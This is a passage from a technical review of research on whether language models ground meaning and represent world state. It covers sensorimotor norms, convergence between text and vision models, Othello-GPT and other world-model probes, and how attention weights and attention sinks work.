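Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, went well beyond colour and geography, which are unusually orderly subjects, and compared models with people on about 4,442 English words, from "flower" to "justice". The human data came from two published sets of ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they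 experience each concept through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google, nearly the same instructions the human raters had received.

The models' ratings were closest to people's for features that don't involve a particular sense or movement. In the study's 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation with the human average of more than 0.90 for pleasantness, but 0.58 for actions of the foot and leg.

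People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with an individual person any less than another person did. They tested four models on seven Glasgow features, and in 16 of the 28 comparisons they found no evidence that the model did worse. They found the same in only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

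Xu and colleagues also compared words by all their sensory ratings together, because comparing one feature at a time misses some similarities. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles because of how it looks and tastes. In this analysis, OpenAI's models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the Glasgow features, but far worse on movement. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement, so not every model shows the study's main result, a steady decline from abstract features to senses to movement. The overall gap is more secure, since it persisted after Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete the words were, and related sets of human ratings gave mostly similar results.

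GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. To see what the images contributed, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each feature correlates with vision in the human ratings. Ease of imagining correlates strongly (0.69), and taste hardly at all (0.01). The models trained on images improved most over the text-only models on the features most correlated with vision. The strength of that correlation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini.

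This is suggestive, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of images is hard to isolate because the companies disclose little about how the models' training differed. Images also seem to be an incomplete explanation. Pictures don't convey taste, yet GPT-4's taste ratings agreed with individual people's almost exactly as well as people agreed with each other, whereas GPT-3.5's had been far below that level. Gemini was also trained on images but remained well below the human level even for vision. Some features also left more room for improvement than others, since GPT-3.5's correlation was already about 0.90 for pleasantness but, according to the preprint, 0.26 for ease of imagining.

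All four models are now several generations old. The more recent *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, by Wu, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert, reports that further training on some of the Lancaster ratings can substantially improve a model's sensorimotor ratings. This training adds numbers but no sensory experience, so the improvement suggests that the original gap was at least partly a lack of information about how people answer such questions. The task was to report what people think, as the instructions for one Glasgow feature stated explicitly. A model could do this perfectly without any link between its words and perception.

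Researchers can also compare concepts by asking for their properties instead of ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, using 21 models in place of the people. It reports a large and consistent gap between the models' lists and the people's. However, Qiu (2025) reports that structured, human-like concepts emerge from language prediction alone, and that they match people's judgements and patterns of brain activity. These results need not conflict, since two systems can organise concepts in broadly the same way and still differ about what a particular concept feels like or which properties to mention first.

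*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains why such differences matter for psychology. If text-only models had the same concepts as models with sensory input, there would be little reason to say that grounding matters for explaining human behaviour. If their concepts differ, human data can eventually show which kind of model is better. This comparison concerns whether a language model resembles a human mind, but the model's states could still refer to flowers even if they differed from human concepts in many ways.

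### Whether text and vision models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models of text and models of images should come to represent the world in the same way because their data come from the same world. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it, for example, both come from the same dog. Their main argument is that few representations work well for many different tasks at once, so models' representations should become more alike as the models become larger and more general. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues allow that the agreement may never be complete, because different senses pick up different information. Touch, for instance, can convey shape but not colour.

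Since two models use unrelated coordinates, comparing their vectors number by number would be pointless. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, a vision model picks out the ten most similar images and a language model the ten most similar captions, and the score is the overlap:

score = (items on both lists) / *k*, with *k* = 10.

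If a picture of a heron and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, the pair scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all 1,024 pairs, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text scored higher when compared with vision models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two statistical effects can inflate the scores in such comparisons. Some measures give higher scores to models with longer vectors, even when the models are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so comparing a 40-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 960 chances for a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by comparing the real scores with those they got after shuffling which caption went with which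 image. After this correction, measures of overall arrangement no longer showed convergence. The models' neighbours still overlapped, although the distances between neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis to say that models converge on which things are near each other.

The overlap also depends on the number of images. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found a score of 0.135 for one pair of models on the original 1,024 images, and 0.008 when there were 15 million to choose from. The lower score amounts to about one shared neighbour for every twelve images. With few images, both models may choose a car as the nearest neighbour of another car because there is nothing closer. With millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

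*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test than ten out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since the scores stayed stable when they counted the nearest one per cent of images instead. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the strict test, so it can be passed. Longer captions didn't close the gap between text and vision either, since the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Text and vision models seem to agree on broad categories but organise the members of each category differently.

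Koepke and colleagues also reported that agreement with vision stopped rising in recent language models. Poor captions may have been part of the reason. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models and found a correlation of 0.46 between their general knowledge and their agreement with vision on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. The correlation was 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people, and still 0.59 when these were cut to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability was not significantly correlated with agreement. Agreement on the good captions exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind of data. However, Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 images at a time, so their results support a rising trend for broad categories but don't address the disagreement over finer distinctions.

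Models may also agree because they share a design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 compared with 0.612 on a measure of overall similarity. Similarity between two language models can therefore be a poor sign that they have learned the same things about the world. This objection is weaker for comparisons between a language model and a vision model, because the two start from different inputs.

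Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, changed a model's representations, whereas the studies above only compared them. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation from the directions in a text-only Llama model to those in Qwen3-VL, which takes images as input. A rotation can't stretch or bend a set of directions, so it can match the two sets only if they already have nearly the same shape. They fitted it on 1,446 words, excluding "dog" and "elephant". They then subtracted the text model's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result into Qwen3-VL's activation space, and added it to the activations for a photo of a dog. Qwen3-VL answered that the photo showed an elephant.

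Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test on 19 image classifiers trained without text on pictures sorted into 1,000 numbered classes. For classes that Murphy and Brostow had left out of the fitting, rotated directions from a language model raised the score of the right class above almost all others. This is the strongest evidence so far that the common structure affects what models do. It is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' finding, because telling an elephant from a dog requires only broad categories.

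### Words through a child's eyes

A system can also learn the link between words and images directly, from the kind of experience a child has. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. According to Scientific American, one network processed the images and another processed written language, and both produced vectors in the same space. Training brought the vector for a video frame closer to the vector for what someone was saying at the time.

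The model learned to match many everyday words to the right objects and could recognise new examples of those objects. It had no built-in rules at the start about how words work, so Vong and colleagues conclude that general-purpose learning can account for important parts of early word meaning. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to recordings from three children. Every version learned links between words and objects, but the versions trained on one child's recordings did much worse than the others. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) replaced still frames with short clips. Its model did slightly worse on the original test, which uses still images, but could also recognise how objects move and turn.

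These models come closer to Harnad's 1990 proposal than any text-only model does, since they learn a detector for balls and attach the word "ball" to it. They had help that a child doesn't get, because they received speech as written words, but they couldn't pick up the ball. By Harnad's present standard they remain ungrounded. Even so, they show that a neural network can learn to connect a useful set of words to images from a few dozen hours of ordinary experience. This suggests that the lack of such a connection in text-only models comes more from their training than from a limit on neural networks.

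### From likeness to reference

Anders Søgaard, who worked on the colour study, has proposed that a system could solve the grounding problem by learning a simple map from a language model's word vectors to a vision model's image vectors. The map would place "dog" among the image vectors for dogs. Eichholtz, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, gives three reasons why such a map wouldn't amount to reference.

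One objection is that the methods for fitting the map bring in meaning from outside, which Eichholtz calls "semantic contamination". Murphy and Brostow's rotation may be an example. They fitted it by pairing each word in one model with the same word or class name in the other, and these pairings depend on what people already know about meaning. Nobody supplied a pairing for "elephant", so its successful transfer is a real discovery about the shape of the two spaces. But the transfer worked only because the researchers had already supplied other pairings.

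Eichholtz also objects that a match between two spaces is a resemblance, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite, found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial layout of Middle-earth. A probe might therefore recover a map of Middle-earth just as it recovers a map of Europe, but there are no real places for the names in Middle-earth to refer to. Conversely, the logic student who knows only one false sentence about Peano can still refer to him, even if nothing in the student's head resembles him.

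The remaining objection is that the vectors lack the kind of history that makes a state represent something and allows it to be wrong. This is true of a map that researchers fit afterwards to measure agreement, as in most of these studies, but it is less convincing as an objection to every possible system. If developers trained a combined model to name objects correctly, and the map survived training because it helped, the map would have the kind of history that Coelho Mollo and Millière require.

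The second condition in their account is that the state carry information about something in the world, and structural similarity is good evidence that it does. The arrangement of colour words in BERT matches the arrangement of colours as people see them too closely for chance, and a text-only model can get information about colours only through people who wrote about what they saw. Harnad can accept this, since he has suggested that regularities in text partly make up for missing grounding. But as with the state for capital cities, even a very close match cannot show whether training selected a state for tracking colours or for predicting what people write about them.

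## Small models trained on worlds whose state is known

It is hard to tell whether BERT's colour words track colours or only what people write about colours, because nobody can collect a second body of English from a world where ripe tomatoes are blue. Researchers can run an equivalent test with a system whose rules they know completely, such as a board game. A program generates millions of sequences from the system, and they train a new model on those sequences alone. At every step they know the system's true state, meaning everything about the past that affects what can happen next, such as the position of the discs on a board. They can check whether the model's activations encode that state, then edit the encoded state and see whether the output changes as the rules require.

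### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A game record lists only the square played on each turn, such as E3, so a reader has to work out each disc's colour from the whole sequence.

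Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million such records, generated by a program that played random legal moves. The model's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. On new games, the model's first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. A second model, trained on championship games, predicted illegal moves 5 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain the first model's accuracy, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model, its error rate on test games was still only 0.02 per cent.

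They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than its error of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. However, the probe did badly on an untrained network.

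Li and colleagues therefore edited the board. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the white disc. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. It averaged 0.06 errors over another 1,000 cases in which no legal game could reach the edited board. The model can't have learned the right moves for those boards from examples, because none of those boards appeared in the training data.

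### Why "mine" and "yours" made the difference

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe works on Othello-GPT after all if it is trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The model encodes discs this way rather than as black or white.

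Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = *m* × *t*.

The direction in the model's activations that represents "black" on one turn represents "white" on the next. To recover a disc's colour, a probe would have to multiply the value for whose disc it is by the value for whose turn it is, and a linear probe can only add them in some proportion. A linear probe for colour can therefore find the empty squares but has trouble telling the two colours apart, and it was right about 75 per cent of the time. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. The model's coding suits its task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in these terms.

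The worry about the earlier probe was therefore partly justified. Its extra layer had been converting one coding into the other, but the board was already in the activations. The new coding also made editing simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction **d** for "mine" to the activations **x**:

**x**′ = **x** + α**d**,

where α sets the size of the change. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

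The board explains only part of what the model does. From about the middle of a game, the model often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Their edits still worked on 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

### Information that a model doesn't use

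In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and tested them against a program that played white. The program made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply, and it succeeded against every model. When it always chose the move that made some illegal reply most probable, it succeeded in 97 per cent of games against a model trained on 10 million random games.

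Another attack chose whichever move made a linear probe least accurate at reading the board from the model's activations. If the model relied on the board the probe read, this should have caused many illegal replies. The attack succeeded in 54 per cent of games against the same model, while moves chosen at random succeeded in 67 per cent. Training a model to encode the board explicitly didn't help much, since the strongest attack then succeeded in 98 per cent of games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the board is readable but plays no causal part in choosing moves.

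This is less direct than editing the model's representation of the board. Their probe also read the last layer, where a model has nearly finished computing its move and may no longer use the board state. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites other work on chess in which editing board features did change a model's moves. Models can evidently differ in whether they use the information a probe finds, and perhaps layers of the same model can too.

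### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

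They propose two stricter measures, based on what a model allows several moves ahead:

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, some continuations are possible after one and not the other. One version of this measure, recall, is the share of those continuations that the model also separates.

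To apply these tests, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and trained models on turn-by-turn directions between two points. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Nearly all of the turns they predicted were valid, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91 per cent of the time for the shortest-route model and 99 per cent for the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues also introduced detours, replacing some of a model's chosen turns with other valid ones, and ran the same tests on the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained.

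| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid sequences, no detours | Valid sequences, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

The Othello model trained on random games passes every test, which strengthens the case that it represents the state of the board. The model trained on shortest routes does badly on every test except ordinary route-finding. With just a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, only 69 per cent of its routes were valid.

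Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their method kept to real streets wherever it could, but the map still included streets that ran in physically impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's, so the model's errors weren't just random.

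The compression score makes the random-walk model look worse than its behaviour does. A pair of routes fails if any of 30 continuations sampled after one route includes a turn that the model gives less than a 1 per cent chance after the other. When the test covered only the next turn, this model scored 100 per cent. The shortest-route model is harder to defend, because its low scores accompany a practical failure.

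### Planetary orbits

In a later paper, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between bodies of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the correct forces and looked at the forces it predicted elsewhere. Software that searches for the formula that best fits the predicted forces found a different one for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when a simple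 method predicted the forces from the true masses, positions and velocities.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. Neighbouring intervals therefore began with unrelated vectors, and a linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86 even after training. The model needs an accurate position to work out the planet's distance from the sun.

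Liu and colleagues instead gave their models exact coordinates and added some noise to make the models more robust. A model given only the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. A model given 100 positions encoded the force less well, at about 0.9, but it encoded the shape of the ellipse at 0.998 and made more accurate predictions. It had learned something closer to Kepler's account than to Newton's. The ellipse is as much a fact about a planet's orbit as the force is, so a model without Newton's law may still represent something beyond its data. But Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits than the original study, and they relied on probes without editing the model's representation of the force or the ellipse to see whether its predictions changed.

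### Whether a patchwork can refer

Othello-GPT may not have one general method for working out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Jennifer Lin and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One reader replied that this may be close to the best an eight-layer transformer can do, because it can't update the board one move at a time through a 60-move game.

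This patchwork affects the model's reliability, but it seems to matter less for reference. A frog's fly detector is also a crude rule, and people who think it represents flies still think so even though a shadow can set it off. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a test close to the one Williams proposed, which requires a state to help cause the relevant behaviour and explain its success. Othello-GPT's board representation appears to pass, regardless of how many rules produce it.

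The taxi models are a harder case. A state that tracks the current intersection could refer to it even if the model's routes imply impossible streets, just as a visitor with a muddled idea of Manhattan can still think about Times Square. But Vafa and colleagues didn't edit this state, so it may be readable but unused, like the boards in most of the chess models. They also reconstructed the impossible map by assuming that all the routes followed one fixed set of streets, so the model may contain no map at all rather than a false one.

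It is also not obvious what Othello-GPT's board represents. A program generated the 20 million games by tracking each position and picking moves from it, so if the model's states refer to any particular positions, those are the best candidates. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a convention links each token to a square. The game records don't determine that convention. If each square swapped names with its counterpart under a 180-degree rotation of the board, every legal game would remain legal and equally probable. As with the names around the table, something besides the relations in the data has to settle which square a token stands for, and the program that produced the games could do so.

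### What counts as a mistake

No particular error rate marks the point where a model stops representing the board, because what counts as an error depends on the function of the model's internal state. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that learning to predict moves can give a state the function of tracking the position. If so, a state that marks an opponent's disc as "mine" misrepresents the board, even when the model then chooses a legal move.

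The evidence also fits a narrower function: the models may track only as much of the board as the next move requires. In the paper on orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained models of Othello further to output the whole board. When the models got the board wrong, the legal moves on that wrong board were often still exactly the right ones. If the function is the narrower one, a wrong disc that makes no difference to the legal moves isn't an error. The edits by Li and Nanda can't be used to choose between these descriptions, because both groups scored them by the legal moves. However, learning to predict moves did help a transformer with a different question about the board. After the same further training, it identified which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a network that started untrained.

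In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 per cent near the end of a game, although its first choice is almost always legal. The model may represent the board incorrectly, or it may represent the board correctly but use that information poorly, and its output alone doesn't show which. Using probes, they could also identify from the model's activations whether a move was illegal and which kind of rule it broke. They leave open whether this information has any causal role.

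### From closed games to ordinary text

A complete record of an Othello game determines the board position, and the training records contain no illegal moves, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of what is true and includes many mistakes. The models in the table also recovered more structure from random games and random walks than from championship play and shortest routes, probably because purposeful sequences cover fewer of the possibilities. People write with purposes too, so text may resemble championship games more than random ones, though there is far more text than game data.

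Larger networks can also learn the game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout. This extends the original finding to other model designs, but not to ordinary language.

Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model trained on ordinary text. They found a pattern of activations that appeared when the model was given descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, or pictures of it. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge. The model clearly uses this pattern, but the experiment is less informative than the Othello edits because no rule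 specifies exactly what a chatbot should write when its bridge pattern is active.

Stories provide a closer parallel to a changing board. In a 2023 test by Kim and Schuster, models had to keep track of objects moving between boxes, and models trained only on text failed even with 175 billion parameters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports success in naturalistic stories by models less than a hundredth of that size. This makes it harder to argue that models can track state only in closed games. But the study measures performance, which doesn't by itself identify the internal states responsible.

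Tests of coherence have given less favourable results, although the models are now old. In the study of taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues also gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set, so it scored only 0.21 on compression. In the study of orbits, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's coordinates and a few of the forces on it, and mostly predicted the other forces badly. The instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, so this tested whether the models would recognise an unlabelled quantity, not whether they could apply Newton's law when asked.

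Long sequences of state changes remain difficult for language models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) includes problems with up to 64,000 state changes, and argues that many tasks involving real source code require more tracking than current language models can do. These failures limit what a model can do with a program. Like factual mistakes, though, they don't show that the model's internal states fail to refer to the program's variables.

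## What attention computes and what its weights show

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only attention moves information between positions in the text. In "Rex was hungry, so his owner fed him", information the model has computed at "Rex" must reach "him" before it can affect the next word. Researchers can draw attention weights as lines between words, and a thick line from "him" to "Rex" looks a lot like reference. How much such a line shows depends on how the model computes the weights.

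### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer with this formula:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three tables of learned weights to produce three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's value goes into the head's output. The formula does this for every position at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*.

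Suppose the model has reached the last word of "dog that barked", and queries and keys have two numbers each, so *d* = 2. The query at "barked" is (2, 0). To score a key against it, the head multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by √2. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, here 6.11, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.

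| Position | Key | Score | Score / √2 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.67 | (1, 2) |
| "that" | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | (4, 0) |
| "barked" | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | (0, 4) |

The head's output is the mixture of the three values:

0.67 × (1, 2) + 0.16 × (4, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 4) ≈ (1.3, 2.0)

After a further multiplication by learned weights, the model adds this result to the vector at "barked".

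The division by √*d* keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Vaswani and colleagues used queries and keys of 64 numbers. If those numbers were independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Two positions whose scores differed by 8 would get weights differing by a factor of about 3,000, and small adjustments during training would hardly change them. Dividing the scores by √64, which is 8, reduces that factor to about 2.7.

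### What a high weight means

The weight of 0.67 on "dog" means that its key matched the query better than the other keys did. Training shaped the tables that produce queries and keys to give good matches where these helped the model predict text. Nothing in the formula connects "dog" to an animal. The head links positions in the input to each other, even in models with image input, where a position may hold part of a picture. If attention contributes to reference, it does so by carrying information that something else has connected to dogs.

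Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and reported that many heads seemed to follow the structure of sentences. But a picture of one head's weights leaves out most of the computation. Their model had eight heads in each attention layer, and the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 16,128 heads in 126 layers. Beckmann and Queloz point out that one head can also do several jobs at once. After the first layer, the vector at "barked" already contains information from "dog", so a later head with a high weight on "barked" may be collecting information about the dog.

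The weights also leave out the values. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, shows that moving an amount of weight δ from position 2 to position 1 changes the head's output by

δ(*v*₁ − *v*₂),

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values at the two positions. If the values are the same, the move changes nothing. Even when the output does change, later layers may not respond to the difference.

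### Weights as probabilities

Chedid also gives conditions under which attention weights are probabilities. The conditions are that exactly one position is the source of the relevant information, that the query equals the key at that position plus normally distributed noise with variance √*d*, and that positions with longer keys are more likely sources, by a specified amount, before the query is observed. Bayes' theorem then gives exactly the attention weights as the probabilities that each position is the source. In the example, "dog", "that" and "barked" would start with probabilities of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, and observing the query (2, 0) would change these to 0.67, 0.16 and 0.16. If each value is the average of what its position would supply as the source, the head's output is the posterior mean, which is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error.

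This gives a clear meaning to mixing the values, but the starting probabilities are chosen to make the equation hold. Attention can therefore be described this way, but trained models may not satisfy the assumptions. The probabilities are also about which position holds the information, not what "dog" refers to.

Even when a hypothesis's probability is correct, it doesn't measure how much the hypothesis influences a prediction. In one of Chedid's examples, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.95 rules out a certain next token, while another, with a probability of 0.05, gives that token a probability of 0.8. The token's predicted probability is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, all of it from the less likely hypothesis.

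### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers used to shade the words of a text by attention weight and treat the darkest words as the reasons for a network's decision. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They added a single layer of attention to recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word, and tested them on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. Jain and Wallace also searched for very different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative review, two different sets of weights both gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive.

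In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, so they hadn't shown that any network would learn such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on some of the datasets, a network did about as well when every word had the same weight. Attention contributed little there, so those datasets couldn't show whether it explains decisions when it does contribute. In another test, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. This network generally did better with the learned weights than with equal ones, so the learned weights did contain information about which words were useful for the task.

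Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted weights that would identify why the network made this prediction and not another, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't think a second explanation makes the first one wrong. Neither paper supports judging a word's importance from its weight without further tests. Caution is even more warranted with current language models, because dozens of layers may separate a weight from the prediction.

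### Attention sinks

In many language models, most attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, which is often a marker that opens every text. Researchers call this an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured it in the Llama 3.1 models in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). In the largest model, 78 per cent of heads gave the opening marker an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 46 per cent in the smallest. The marker contains no information about a particular text because it is always the same token and can't receive information from later positions.

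According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, the leading explanation for sinks is that a head needs a way to add almost nothing to its output. Softmax weights have to add up to 1 even if no position holds anything useful. If all three scores in the example were −5, each position would still get a weight of one third, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A head can avoid adding irrelevant information by putting its weight on a token whose value is close to zero, and the survey cites several studies that found unusually small values at sinks. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it.

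Barbero and colleagues describe an attention head in Google's Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it puts its weight on the opening marker. Of the tokens they plotted, the opening marker has the smallest value and the apostrophe has the largest.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model put much of its weight on ordinary tokens when there was no trigger, it could output zero only if their values were close to zero, but then it couldn't compute their average when the trigger came. As the model's error approaches zero, its weight on the first token must therefore approach 1 at every position without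 a trigger. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink, using a form of attention whose weights needn't add up to 1.

The opening marker can still be important to a model. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from the input of a small model trained with the marker always in first place, the model's average surprisal, measured with natural logarithms, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. They argue that sinks keep the vectors at different positions from blending together over many layers. In Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other positions much more when the marker was missing. A large weight on the marker can therefore be a sign that the computation depends on the marker, but not that the marker matters to what the text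 is about.

The explanation may not cover every sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to a set of components. Each component is missing from some other model that still has a sink, and the paper concludes that sinks have no single mechanism. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which sinks carry global information that affects the output. A fixed opening marker couldn't carry information about a particular input, but sinks also form on image patches, which could.

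### Designs that remove the sink

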